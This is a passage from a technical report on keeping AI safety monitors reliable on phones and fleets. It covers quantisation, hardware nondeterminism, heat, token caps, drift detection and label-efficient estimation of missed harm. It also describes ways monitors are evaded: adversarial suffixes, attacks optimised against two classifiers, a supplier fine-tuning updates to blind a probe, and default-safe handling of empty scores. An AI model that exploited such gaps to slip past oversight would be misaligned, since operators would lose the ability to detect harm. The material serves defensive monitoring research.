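The difference comes from how far the top score leads the second. If rounding moves every score by at most ε, the top result always stays first when it leads by at least 2ε. With an ε of 0.02, a document that scores 0.80 stays first if the runner-up scores 0.76 or less, but may lose to one that scores 0.79. Training a classifier pushes the correct class above every other class, which creates wide gaps. Training a retriever separates the right document only from a sample of wrong ones, so the closest competitors often score almost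 the same.

Standard quality measures miss much of the change that compression causes. When an 8-billion-parameter retriever was compressed, its usual ranking score fell by only 3.1%, but one in six of the queries that had returned a relevant document in first place no longer did. Zhou and colleagues then connected a smaller compressed retriever to an uncompressed language model and asked 2,255 factual questions. Between 24% and 32% of the answers changed, depending on the quantisation method, while accuracy moved by at most 1.6 points.

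Two phones with identical document collections can give a monitor different text for the same question. The Wikipedia experiment by She et al. showed that guards react to retrieved text, but no published test seems to measure a monitor's error rates with a compressed retriever. Operators should therefore use the phones' own retriever, not the uncompressed version on a server, when they rerun the stored reference questions.

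### Guards that fit on a phone

Compression can also produce a good monitor. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a 4-bit guard from Meta that is seven times smaller than the 1-billion-parameter version. The smaller guard had a better F1 and false-positive rate in English, and its F1 was as good or better in five of eight other languages. On a Motorola Razr phone, it produced at least 30 tokens a second and began its answer within 2.5 seconds. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model only fourfold, so the smaller guard must also have fewer weights. An operator should therefore treat it as a new monitor that needs its own threshold.

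*LiteLMGuard*, from May 2025, describes a far smaller guard with 15 million parameters. It classifies each prompt as answerable or not before the prompt reaches the phone's language model. Because the guard is a separate text classifier, compressing the language model cannot change the guard's score. Its developers separated the two partly because an attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful once someone quantises it.

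The guard took about 135 milliseconds per prompt on average. It took about 155 milliseconds on a Pixel 8 but sometimes only 105 on a Samsung S21, the oldest of the three phones tested. The guard filtered 94% of prompts correctly and removed at least 87% of the unsafe replies that seven small language models gave without it.

Both external test sets contained only harmful instructions, so these results provide little evidence about false alarms. On the developers' own test data, the guard caught 98.4% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 2.9% of harmless ones. The published rates are consistent with the guard blocking seven of about 240 harmless prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 6%. At 2.9%, the example fleet would produce about 583,000 false flags a day, and only 3% of all flags would be correct.

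### The same file on different chips

The same model file can give different answers on different hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Different chips and software libraries add the numbers in a language model's long sums in different orders.

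In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) ran two small language models on a Mac and on a Qualcomm robotics board, using the same 4-bit files and the same multiple-choice questions about drone missions. Of 1,999 answers, 56 differed between the machines for one model and 224 for the other. The differences recurred when the researchers repeated the runs. The same model was more accurate on both machines, so a comparison of average accuracy would have missed most of these differences. The two machines ran different software, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from the chip's.

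Monitors with a threshold depend on the score itself, which can change even when the top answer doesn't. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 small text classifiers and changed one serving condition at a time. Scores were identical when conditions were repeated. At full precision, changing how many texts were processed together changed no labels. In a common 16-bit format, the same change shifted predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points, though labels changed mainly where the top two classes were nearly tied. These classifiers sorted reviews, news and emotions, so safety monitors may be more or less sensitive.

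Judges that reason before their verdict have an extra weakness, because one changed word can change everything they write afterwards. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), outputs differed across three types of data-centre GPU on 31% to 100% of problems, even though the models always chose their most probable next token. Such differences can still have little effect on average accuracy. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), about 58% of one model's outputs differed between two GPUs, but no configuration's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point.

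A rough calculation shows that a monitor's verdicts could change while its error rates stay almost the same. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold gives a 1% false-positive rate, and moving to another chip adds random differences a tenth as large as the scores' spread. The false-positive rate would rise to about 1.03%, but about 0.2% of benign prompts would receive a different verdict, or 42,000 a day on the example fleet. Roughly a tenth of the original false flags would disappear, and new ones would replace them.

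An operator who reruns a disputed prompt on a server may fail to reproduce the flag. For a fair comparison, the operator needs reference scores for each combination of chip and software library. A lab can collect these scores on a few test devices without any user data.

### Heat and low batteries

Phones slow down when they get hot. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), sustained use cut a language model's speed by 41.5% on an iPhone and 15% on a Samsung S24 Ultra. The Samsung result came from a restricted setup with the display off. With looser settings, the operating system had forced the graphics chip down to its minimum speed.

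These measurements cover only speed. No published study seems to measure how heat or low-battery modes affect a monitor's scores, and a slower clock does not by itself change the result of a calculation. The plausible danger is that the monitor misses a deadline. The phone guard by Zhang, Li and Chen has a median delay of 4.7 seconds. If it slowed as much as the model on the iPhone did, the median would rise to 8 seconds, and an app that stopped waiting after 6 seconds would miss most of the guard's verdicts.

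Software that responds to heat could also change the monitor directly. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) suggests that assistants switch to a smaller model or write shorter answers when a phone gets hot. If the app switched the monitor to a smaller model, the threshold set for the original model would no longer fit. If it shortened a reasoning judge's output, the judge might never reach its verdict.

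### Empty answers and default scores

Leong measured how often reasoning models used as judges fail to return a valid score when their total output tokens are capped. Each model was asked to rate a prompt's risk between 0 and 1. Hidden reasoning counts towards the cap, so a model can reach it before writing a score. With a cap of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid score in 100 attempts. With 500 tokens, they returned valid scores at least 99% of the time and separated harmful from benign prompts perfectly.

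For o3, a 2025 model, Leong also tested caps in between. Half of simple benign prompts received a score at 46 tokens. Harmful prompts with an attack suffix, a string of characters chosen by computer search to fool a classifier, needed 117. The share of prompts that receive a score at a cap of B tokens follows an S-shaped curve:

P(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(B − B₅₀))).

B₅₀ is the cap at which half the prompts receive a score. The steepness k is 0.173 for the benign prompts and 0.047 for the harmful ones. The table applies both curves to the example fleet, assuming all its harmful prompts carry such a suffix.

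| Token cap | Benign prompts without a score each day | Harmful prompts without a score each day |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 9,990,000 | 19,300 |
| 59 | 1,900,000 | 18,800 |
| 80 | 56,000 | 17,000 |
| 117 | about 100 | 10,000 |
| 164 | almost none | 2,000 |

With a cap of 80 tokens, the judge would score 99.7% of harmless prompts but fail to score 85% of attacks, so a developer who tested it only on harmless prompts would conclude that the cap was fine. The curves are based on only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind at each cap. The harmful prompts were also longer, so Leong could not tell whether harmfulness, length or the suffix caused the difference.

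Heat could move a phone to a different part of this curve by slowing it down. A phone that produces 30 tokens a second can generate 150 in five seconds, but only 88 if it slows by 41.5%. A judge with o3's curves would then score 20% of the attacks instead of 83%, while still scoring nearly every benign prompt. Nobody has measured this on a phone, and a small judge would have different curves, but the example shows why a time limit needs testing on hot devices and with harmful prompts.

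The damage depends on what the software records when a monitor returns no score. Leong's program recorded an empty answer as 1.0, the highest risk, so 12 of 31 models appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous, and Leong at first suspected their safety training. A program that recorded empty answers as "safe" would instead pass every unscored attack. If a share m of harmful prompts receive no score and pass, and the monitor catches a share r of the rest, its real true-positive rate is r(1 − m). With r at 70% and m at 85%, that rate is 10.5%.

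An empty answer from a monitor should count as a failed check, never as "safe". The software should store it as missing, then retry with a larger token cap or send the prompt to another monitor. Retrying may not be enough, since GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini still gave no valid score for any of ten attack prompts when Leong reran several models with at least 200 tokens. The operator should count missing scores separately for each cohort, because mixing them with real verdicts would distort both error rates.

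Invalid numbers need the same treatment. Two of Leong's stored scores were 5.0 and 1945.0, on a scale that ends at 1. Michelson and colleagues' first 4-bit conversion of a Gemma model produced "not a number" values. Under standard computer arithmetic, such a value never counts as greater than or equal to a threshold, so a simple monitor would pass the prompt.

### Evidence that fades by the clock

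Some monitors add up weak evidence over many steps instead of judging each one alone. They usually let old evidence fade, and it matters whether it fades per second or per observation. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, tested this on recordings of 20 coding agents, using a simple monitor that adds 0.15 to its score whenever an action produces an error:

sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ · 2^(−Δt/150) + 0.15eᵢ, with a maximum of 1.

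Here eᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and Δt is the number of seconds since the last action. The score halves every 150 seconds, and the monitor raises an alarm at 0.7.

To hold the average score at 0.7, new errors must offset the decay, so the share of actions that must be errors is roughly 0.7(1 − 2^(−Δt/150))/0.15.

| Seconds between actions | Share of errors needed to stay at the threshold |
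|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3% |
| 15 | 31% |
| 30 | 60% |
| 60 | 113%, which is impossible |

Modgil replayed the recordings with different artificial gaps between actions, and the results match this arithmetic. With no gap, the monitor crossed the threshold in all 20 recordings and then stayed in alarm almost continuously. With gaps of 60 seconds or more, it never raised an alarm, although the agents made the same errors.

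Device speed changes the time between actions in the same way, though the experiment did not involve phones. If heat stretched that time from 15 seconds to 26, the share of errors needed to trigger an alarm would rise from 31% to about 52%. A monitor tuned on a fast device could therefore miss problems on a slow one, while the reverse could cause constant alarms.

Modgil also tested a monitor that subtracts a fixed 0.1 after each action, regardless of how much time has passed. It raised alarms at exactly the same actions for every time gap. This doesn't necessarily make it useful, because it typically raised 26 alarms in recordings of only 25 to 59 actions. Its threshold would still need tuning, but the same setting would work at any speed.

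Fading evidence per observation works less well when people use a device irregularly. If evidence loses half its weight every 20 prompts, that takes a day for someone who types 20 prompts a day, but almost three weeks for someone who types one. An operator who wants old evidence to expire can add a separate time limit, such as resetting the score after a week, as long as the limit is much longer than any delay the device might cause.

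## Detecting drift without labels

An operator who never learns which verdicts were right can still compare the monitor's scores with those stored at release. The easiest way is to rerun the stored prompts after a planned update. Monitoring live traffic takes more work, since the scores have to be collected from users' devices, and the results are harder to interpret because the prompts change too.

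### Re-scoring stored prompts after an update

Before sending out an update, the operator can run the benign reference set through the new configuration and count the prompts that reach the threshold. If 1% reached it at release and 5% reach it now, the false-positive rate has risen fivefold. This needs no new labels, because the operator already knows the prompts are benign.

As when setting the threshold, a sample of 1,000 prompts makes the count noisy, with a relative error of about 32%. Shire and Kim also tested an estimate that uses every score. It assumes that benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of benign prompts at or above the threshold T is then

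f = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The operator calculates μ₀ and σ₀ from the scores at release, and μ₁ and σ₁ from the new scores of the same prompts. The ratio of the two shares is

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

G estimates the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2, Shire and Kim's cutoff for failing closed, or at most 0.5, their cutoff for failing open.

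Suppose benign scores at release have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.326, which gives a 1% false-positive rate. After an update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.1. The threshold is now (2.326 − 0.5)/1.1 = 1.66 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4.8% of benign scores exceed the threshold. G is about 4.8, so the check raises an alarm. On the example fleet, false flags would rise from 199,800 to about 970,000 a day.

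If scores are normal, the estimate from 1,000 prompts has a relative error of about 16%, half that of the count. But in eight of Shire and Kim's nine combinations of base-model update and dataset, the top 1% of benign scores started higher than a normal distribution predicts. Dividing one estimate by the other cancels part of the error this causes.

### Which check to trust

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. In about 103 of them, the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

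| Check | What it measures | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | Ranking of stored harmful and benign prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
| Average thresholded confidence | Share of prompts below a preset confidence level | 47.9% | over 89.8% |
| Estimated rate | Mean and spread of benign scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | Stored benign prompts at or above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
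| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Any difference between old and new benign scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule, built from Duan's criteria for stale probes, is nearly useless here because the updates preserved the ranking. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is too sensitive because it reacts to any change in the distribution, including changes among low scores that move no prompt across the threshold. If 33 of an operator's 99 updates were damaging, the test would catch 32 of them and raise about 30 false alarms, while the estimated-rate check would catch 30 and raise about 7. These figures are rough because the 156 cells come from only seven updates and neighbouring layers of one model behave alike.

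The estimate and the direct count performed almost equally well. An operator with 5,000 stored prompts may as well count, because counting requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The estimate is more useful when only a mean and a standard deviation are available, which may be the case when the scores come from phones.

Comparing activations directly is a poor substitute for either. When the base model was updated from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity measure for activations stayed at or above 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, but the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled.

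The operator also has to decide where to run the check. Shire and Kim ran one unchanged model on two types of data-centre GPU. The activations were bit-identical at only one of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. A different type of server may therefore be good enough for checking server deployments. Shire and Kim did not test phones, which differ from servers in chip, software and compression.

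Benign prompts cannot measure how well the probe detects harm. Shire and Kim simulated a malicious supplier who fine-tunes an update so that the probe gives lower scores to one category of harm. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 points without triggering the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. To find that kind of damage, the operator needs stored harmful prompts with labels, which the next section covers. A fixed set of prompts also cannot show that users or attackers have changed, so the operator needs some measurements from live traffic.

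### Averages on live traffic

The cheapest live signals are averages of what the monitor already produces. Xin and colleagues tracked several signals separately and updated their toxicity classifier when any one of them passed its alarm level. Three of the signals require only the classifier's output: the average probability that a comment is toxic, the share of comments it flags, and its average uncertainty. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

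H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability of toxicity. Entropy is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.08 when p is 0.01. A fourth signal, the measure of overall change in wording described earlier, requires the text but no labels.

| Signal | Civil Comments, 2017 | DynaHate, a set of difficult hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wording | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Average entropy | +0.007 | +0.219, alarm |
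| Average toxic probability | −0.001 | +0.141, alarm |
| Share flagged | −0.001 | +0.165, alarm |

On Civil Comments, identity attacks had become more common but recall had barely changed. Only the signals that relied on human annotation raised an alarm.

On DynaHate, where the classifier caught only 71% of toxic items, three of the four raised an alarm. But the published error rates imply that about 55% of DynaHate items were toxic, compared with about a fifth of the reference data if recall there was at its 85% target. With more toxic items, the average toxic probability and the share flagged should rise even if the classifier works perfectly. An alarm from either shows that something changed, but someone still has to find out whether the monitor is at fault.

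Averages also need a suitable baseline. In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a production system at the retailer Target in which a language model rates how well product recommendations fit. This model may change without notice, as a safety monitor's judge may. Every four hours, the system stores the average score, the median, the share of scores low enough to trigger an alert and the number of items rated. It compares the latest run with the past 7 days to find sudden changes, and the past 7 days with the past 30 to find gradual ones. It issues a warning if the alert share rises by at least 15 percentage points in the first comparison or 10 in the second.

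Both comparisons can miss slow drift. The 7-day average lags by about 3.5 days and the 30-day average by about 15, so if the alert share rises steadily by r points a day, the gap between them stays at about 11.5r. A rise of 0.5 points a day produces a gap of 5.75 points, which is too small for a warning, even though the share would go from 1% to 16% in a month. Lower warning levels would help, and a safety monitor that flags 1% of prompts would need them anyway. Comparing against a fixed record from release avoids this problem. Nesen and colleagues intend their checks to complement regular re-scoring of a fixed set.

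### A sliding window of scores

An average can stay constant while the distribution around it changes. Leong tested a monitor that compares whole distributions. It keeps the most recent 100 or 200 scores and measures the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of a fixed reference sample:

D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|.

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 99% of the reference scores and 70% of the scores in the window are at or below 0.5, D is at least 0.29. Each new score replaces the oldest one in the window, and the monitor recalculates D. Leong ran 50 streams of ordinary prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those maxima.

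The main experiment had 800 cells: four safety classifiers, five kinds of shifted prompts, two window lengths and 20 random repetitions of each combination. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 86.8% of cells, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift and stayed silent on a matching stream with no shift. The other cells failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts, as the monitor eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream. With a window of 100, the alarm came 39.7 prompts after the shift on average. Across both window lengths, the average delay ranged from about 24 to 94 prompts depending on the classifier and the kind of shift, so one classifier's delay does not reliably predict another's.

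The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were all harmless, so even a perfect classifier would give the two groups different scores. The experiment therefore measures how quickly the monitor detects a change in scores, but provides little evidence about whether it detects a loss of accuracy. For example, one kind of shifted prompt hid a harmful passage inside a long harmless text, but the software cut off every text after 1,000 characters. This accidentally left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples, and the monitor still raised alarms.

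The shift was also total, from no shifted prompts to nothing else. Suppose instead that a share p of traffic changes and the new prompts have the score distribution G. The window's distribution is then (1 − p)F_reference + pG, apart from sampling noise, so

D = p × max|G − F_reference| ≤ p.

D can never exceed the share of traffic that has changed. In one of Leong's tests, the alarm level was 0.187 with 500 reference scores and 0.292 with 100. Apart from sampling noise, a new kind of prompt would therefore have to make up at least 19% of traffic to trigger an alarm with the larger reference sample and at least 29% with the smaller one. In Leong's simulation of a constant low-rate attack, this monitor needed a share of 20% to detect the attack in at least 80% of runs. The larger reference sample takes almost no extra resources and improves detection a lot. When shifted prompts rose to 30%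 of the stream, the monitor caught all ten streams with 500 reference scores and four of ten with 100.

On the example fleet, a doubling of harmful prompts from 0.1% to 0.2% would change D by at most 0.001. Even with a perfectly known reference, a standard test needs about 1.8 million independent scores to detect a change that small. The whole fleet produces that many in a little over two hours. But a test that sensitive would also detect changes in traffic caused by holidays and football matches.

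### Weak signals and mixed traffic

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better suited to a small, persistent change. In its usual form, the monitor updates a running total after each score s:

C_new = max(0, C_old + (s − μ₀)/σ₀ − k).

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of scores on normal traffic, and k is a small allowance. With k = 0.5, a score 10 standard deviations above the mean adds 9.5 to the total, and about 19 average scores bring it back to zero. The total therefore builds up when such scores arrive more often than once in 20 prompts.

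Leong simulated traffic in which 12% of prompts were shifted. CUSUM detected the change after 88 prompts on average, while the sliding window took 1,421 and detected it in only 55% of runs. CUSUM could also detect a 4% share of shifted prompts after about 930 prompts, but that share is still 40 times the total harmful share on the example fleet. The simulated scores also came from a simplified distribution.

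Ordinary variety in traffic causes false alarms. Leong set the sliding window's alarm level on prompts from one safety dataset, then added harmless conversations, code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% of streams, mainly because of the creative writing. Resetting the alarm level on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. On mixed traffic, CUSUM raised a false alarm on every stream in one run, but its false-alarm rate hardly changed in another, and Leong did not find out why. Operators should set alarm levels using their own traffic, and test CUSUM on that traffic before relying on it.

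### Attacks that look like normal traffic

All these signals depend on changes in the scores. An attack that fools the monitor produces low scores, like those of harmless prompts. Leong inserted 22 harmful prompts into a stream, each with a computer-generated suffix that had fooled one classifier. Most scored about 0.01, and the sliding window on that classifier's scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs.

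A second monitor can help if the attack does not fool both. Leong took 49 prompts that had evaded one classifier, scored them with other classifiers, and raised an alarm when the two scores differed by more than they did on 95% of clean inputs. Llama Guard 3 exposed 37 of the 49. A small classifier with the same architecture as the first exposed 46, so the second monitor need not be large. But at this threshold, 5% of clean inputs would also raise an alarm, which is about a million a day on the example fleet. The operator could not review them all, but can use the rate of disagreement as a drift signal. An attacker with access to both models can also optimise against both. In a related test, this fooled both classifiers on six of 13 prompts that they had first scored as unsafe.

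### Estimating whether each verdict is right

Sandoval and Topcu trained small probes on a safety classifier's activations to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong. One probe handles prompts and replies that the classifier passed, where an error means missed harm, and the other handles those it blocked, where an error means a false alarm. Training requires labels, which came from a language model applying a written policy, but monitoring afterwards does not.

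If the estimated error probabilities are accurate on current traffic, their average equals the error rate. Suppose the classifier passes 1,000 items, of which 900 have an estimated error probability of 1% and 100 have one of 20%. The expected number of missed harmful items is 9 + 20 = 29. None of the signals above gives an estimate of missed harm. However, a new attack may make the probabilities inaccurate just when the operator needs them, as Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge.

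Their alarm therefore counts verdicts whose estimated probability of being right falls below 0.5 or below 0.95, with separate counts for passed and blocked items. A running total similar to CUSUM grows when these verdicts become more common than in clean traffic.

In the main test, Llama Guard 3 screened 2,000 ordinary items, then 19,000 more in which one new category of harm rose steadily from zero to 30% of traffic. The test was run ten times for each of ten categories. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. At that level, about 7,300 items had arrived since the category first appeared, and roughly 420 of them belonged to it. The alarm also went off in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic, which is within the 30% that Sandoval and Topcu had allowed for but too often for a large fleet.

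A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's ordinary scores did about as well. It also detected all 100 attacks, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. The extra probes are hard to justify for detection alone, but they do indicate the direction of the problem. All 100 first alarms came from passed items, as they should when harm gets through. In 20 further runs built to cause wrongful blocking, all first alarms came from blocked items.

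The third method in the comparison, average thresholded confidence, raised an alarm on every clean run because the share of low-confidence items had risen from 6.1% to 7.3%. It had also missed about half of the damaged cells in Shire and Kim's comparison. Both results support Sahoo and colleagues' advice not to rely on confidence scores alone to detect failure.

Repeated attacks can also weaken the drift signal. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of attacks and, after each successful repair, added the latest attack to the reference traffic, which the alarm treats as normal. Two sequences ended with an attack that never raised an alarm. By then, earlier attacks made up 54% and 43% of the reference traffic.

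### Pooling scores across a cohort

All these studies analysed a single stream of traffic. A phone that handles 20 prompts a day needs five days to fill a window of 100 and, with an average delay of 39.7 prompts, would take about another two days to detect a shift. Its owner might also take up a new hobby in that time and cause a false alarm. The operator therefore has to pool scores from devices in the same cohort.

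If the example fleet has 500 cohorts of 2,000 devices, each cohort produces 40,000 prompts a day and fills a window of 100 in under four minutes. These scores carry less information than 40,000 independent ones, because one person's prompts resemble each other. With m prompts per device and a correlation of ρ between the scores from one device, n pooled scores are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

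independent scores. For 20 prompts per device and a correlation of 0.1, 40,000 scores are worth about 13,800. An operator who ignores this will set alarm levels too low. A limit on how many scores one device can contribute also stops a few heavy users from dominating the cohort.

Cohorts that are too broad hide problems. If a faulty update reaches 5% of a cohort's devices, D can rise by at most about 0.05. Devices should therefore move to a new cohort as soon as they install an update.

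Faster data also means more chances for false alarms. The false-alarm rates in Leong's main experiment, 2% to 9.5% depending on the classifier, apply to streams of 500 prompts. A cohort of 2,000 devices produces 80 streams of that length a day. At a 2% rate, each cohort would raise 1.6 false alarms a day, or 800 across the fleet. The operator can avoid this by testing each cohort once a day on all its scores, with an alarm threshold set to limit false alarms over a whole month of tests.

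### False alarms across 500 cohorts

If each of 500 cohorts has a 1% chance of a false alarm per month, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given month is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

| Monthly false-alarm chance per cohort | Expected false alarms a month | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

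Five false alarms a month may be acceptable if each takes an hour to investigate. If an alarm automatically withdraws an update, the operator will want the stricter level in the last row. For a single test on an average score, cutting the false-alarm chance from 1% to 0.01% only about doubles the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given shift.

A compromise is to limit the share of alarms that are false. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the operator ranks the 500 cohorts from lowest to highest p-value, the probability of a change at least as large as the observed one if nothing has drifted. The operator then finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.10 × k/500 and investigates the first k cohorts. If the cohorts are independent, at most 10% of those investigated will be false alarms on average. A cohort that drifts alone needs a p-value of at most 0.0002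 to be investigated, but when 20 cohorts drift together, 0.004 is enough for each.

The pattern of alarms across cohorts can also help explain them. If 20 cohorts share a new monitor version, the probability that three or more of them raise false alarms in the same month is about one in a thousand. Alarms in all 500 cohorts on the same day suggest a news event or a holiday, since separate updates would rarely coincide.

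### What devices can send

Devices can support most of these checks without sending a single prompt. Each day, a phone could report its configuration, the number of prompts, the number of flags, the number of missing scores, the sum of the scores and the sum of their squares. The server adds up the reports from a cohort and calculates

μ = (sum of scores)/n and σ² = (sum of squares)/n − μ².

The estimated-rate formula uses these quantities. On live traffic, it gives only an estimate of the flag rate, because the prompts are new and some are harmful.

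A histogram, which counts the scores in each of perhaps 20 ranges, also allows a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The server can compare the distributions only at the boundaries between ranges, so it may underestimate D. Placing one boundary at the threshold and several just below it helps, because a small shift would turn the scores there into flags. Histograms from different devices can be added together, unlike the medians that Nesen and colleagues store for each run. For the method of Sandoval and Topcu, a phone would report four counts, provided it can run the extra probes.

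Even a count can be sensitive, since a report of three flags reveals something about the phone's owner. Secure aggregation reveals only the cohort's total to the server. In a simple version, two phones share a secret random number, say 17. One has 3 flags and sends 3 + 17 = 20, and the other has 1 flag and sends 1 − 17 = −16. The server adds these to get 4 but can't recover either phone's count.

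The server can also add random noise to the total, so that the published figure barely depends on any one device. In a cohort of 2,000, the example monitor produces about 428 flags a day. If no device can contribute more than 20, a common privacy setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 28. Doubling the false-positive rate would raise the count to about 827, which would still be obvious. If every phone instead added that much noise to its own report, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of about 1,265 and hide the change.

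The operator cannot read the prompts behind an alarm from summaries, but can send test prompts to the phones. One hundred devices in a cohort could each score 50 prompts from the benign reference set and return the full scores without revealing anything about their owners. This would take each device 50 seconds at one second per prompt, and together they would cover 5,000 prompts on the actual chips and software. If those scores match the ones from release while the live histogram has moved, the cause is a change in traffic rather than in the monitor.

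## Using scarce labels to measure missed harm and raise alarms

Neither score-only alarms nor flag counts show how many harmful prompts the monitor lets through. To find out, someone has to read and label a sample of unflagged prompts. If prompts stay on users' devices, the sample again depends on volunteers, and attackers probably won't volunteer.

### Three misses in 10,000 prompts

The example fleet leaves about 19.8 million prompts unflagged each day, and 6,000 of them, or 0.03%, are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged prompts would contain about three harmful ones. An operator who finds exactly three can say with 95% confidence only that the fleet misses between about 1,200 and 17,000 harmful prompts a day. If the true number doubled to 12,000, the next sample would still contain three or fewer about 15% of the time.

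The relative error of such an estimate is about 1/√(nh), where n is the number of labels and h is the harmful share of unflagged prompts. Cutting it to 10% would take about 330,000 labels, or 5,500 hours of reading at one minute per prompt. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of labels needed grows inversely with the failure rate, and that finding no failures does not establish that the rate is zero. If 2,000 labelled prompts contain no harmful ones, the true share could still be as high as 0.15%, which would mean almost 30,000 missed prompts a day.

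### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Prompts that score just below the threshold are more likely to be harmful than prompts that score far below it. The operator can divide the unflagged prompts into score bands, label a larger share of the top band, and weight each result by the number of prompts it represents:

estimated missed harm = Σⱼ (Nⱼ/nⱼ)hⱼ.

Here Nⱼ is the number of unflagged prompts in band j, nⱼ is the number of those we label, and hⱼ is the number of labeled prompts that are harmful. The table applies this to the example fleet, with a made-up spread of the 6,000 misses across bands.

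| Score band | Unflagged prompts | Missed harmful prompts | Labels | Harmful prompts found, on average | Prompts each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 200,000 | 4,500 | 2,000 | 45 | 100 |
| Middle | 1,800,000 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 2 | 600 |
| Far below the threshold | 17,786,200 | 300 | 5,000 | 0.08 | 3,557 |

With the same 10,000 labels, the operator now finds about 47 harmful prompts instead of three. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) falls from about 3,400 missed prompts a day to about 1,500. Random sampling would need about 53,000 labels to match that. Without the weights, the operator would conclude that 0.47% of unflagged prompts are harmful, which is 15 times the true share.

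This works even when the monitor's scores are poor. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but still right on average, because a human decides each label. When the scores are informative, the gain in precision can be large. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a model that finds the few paragraphs about wages in a large collection of interview notes. Drawing equal samples from ten score bands, with weights, cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

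Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also vary the chance of selection within each band, so that items the classifier is unsure about are more likely to be labelled. On a company's own data, where the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, 500 labels gave a mean squared error 6.3 times lower than random sampling did. Sampling by uncertainty without bands was riskier. On a small breast cancer dataset, it did slightly worse than random sampling because the uncertainty score predicted the errors poorly, but adding bands made it better than random. None of the six datasets came from a safety monitor, and misses on the example fleet are about 15 times rarer than errors in the company's data.

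### Misses far below the threshold

In the table, the lowest band contains 90% of the unflagged prompts but only 5% of the missed harm. Suppose a new attack adds 3,000 harmful prompts a day that the monitor scores as clearly safe, raising total misses from 6,000 to 9,000. An operator who labels nothing in the lowest band will never notice the attack. Even when the operator does label prompts there, about 40% of audits would find no harmful ones in that band and would estimate roughly 5,700 misses, the same as before the attack. An audit that finds one adds 3,557 to its estimate, so the results also vary widely from day to day.

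Confident misses like these are common in at least one kind of monitor. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts and kept it fixed. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack, and gave the attacks they missed an average probability of 0.99 to 1.00 of being safe. The usual measure of how well probabilities match outcomes hid the problem because benign inputs dominate the average. For one detector, the error was 0.06 over all inputs but 0.91 over attacks alone.

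Most benign prompts also score very close to zero, so an attack that scores 0.005 may still rank above nearly all of them. Operators should therefore define the bands by rank instead of by raw score.

A second monitor can help find the rest. Suppose it disagrees with the first on three quarters of missed attacks and 5% of clean prompts, as Llama Guard 3 did in Leong's test. The two monitors would then disagree on roughly 890,000 prompts in the lowest band, including about 2,500 of the band's 3,300 harmful ones. Labelling 2,500 of the disputed prompts would find about seven harmful ones, whereas 5,000 labels spread over the whole band would find about one.

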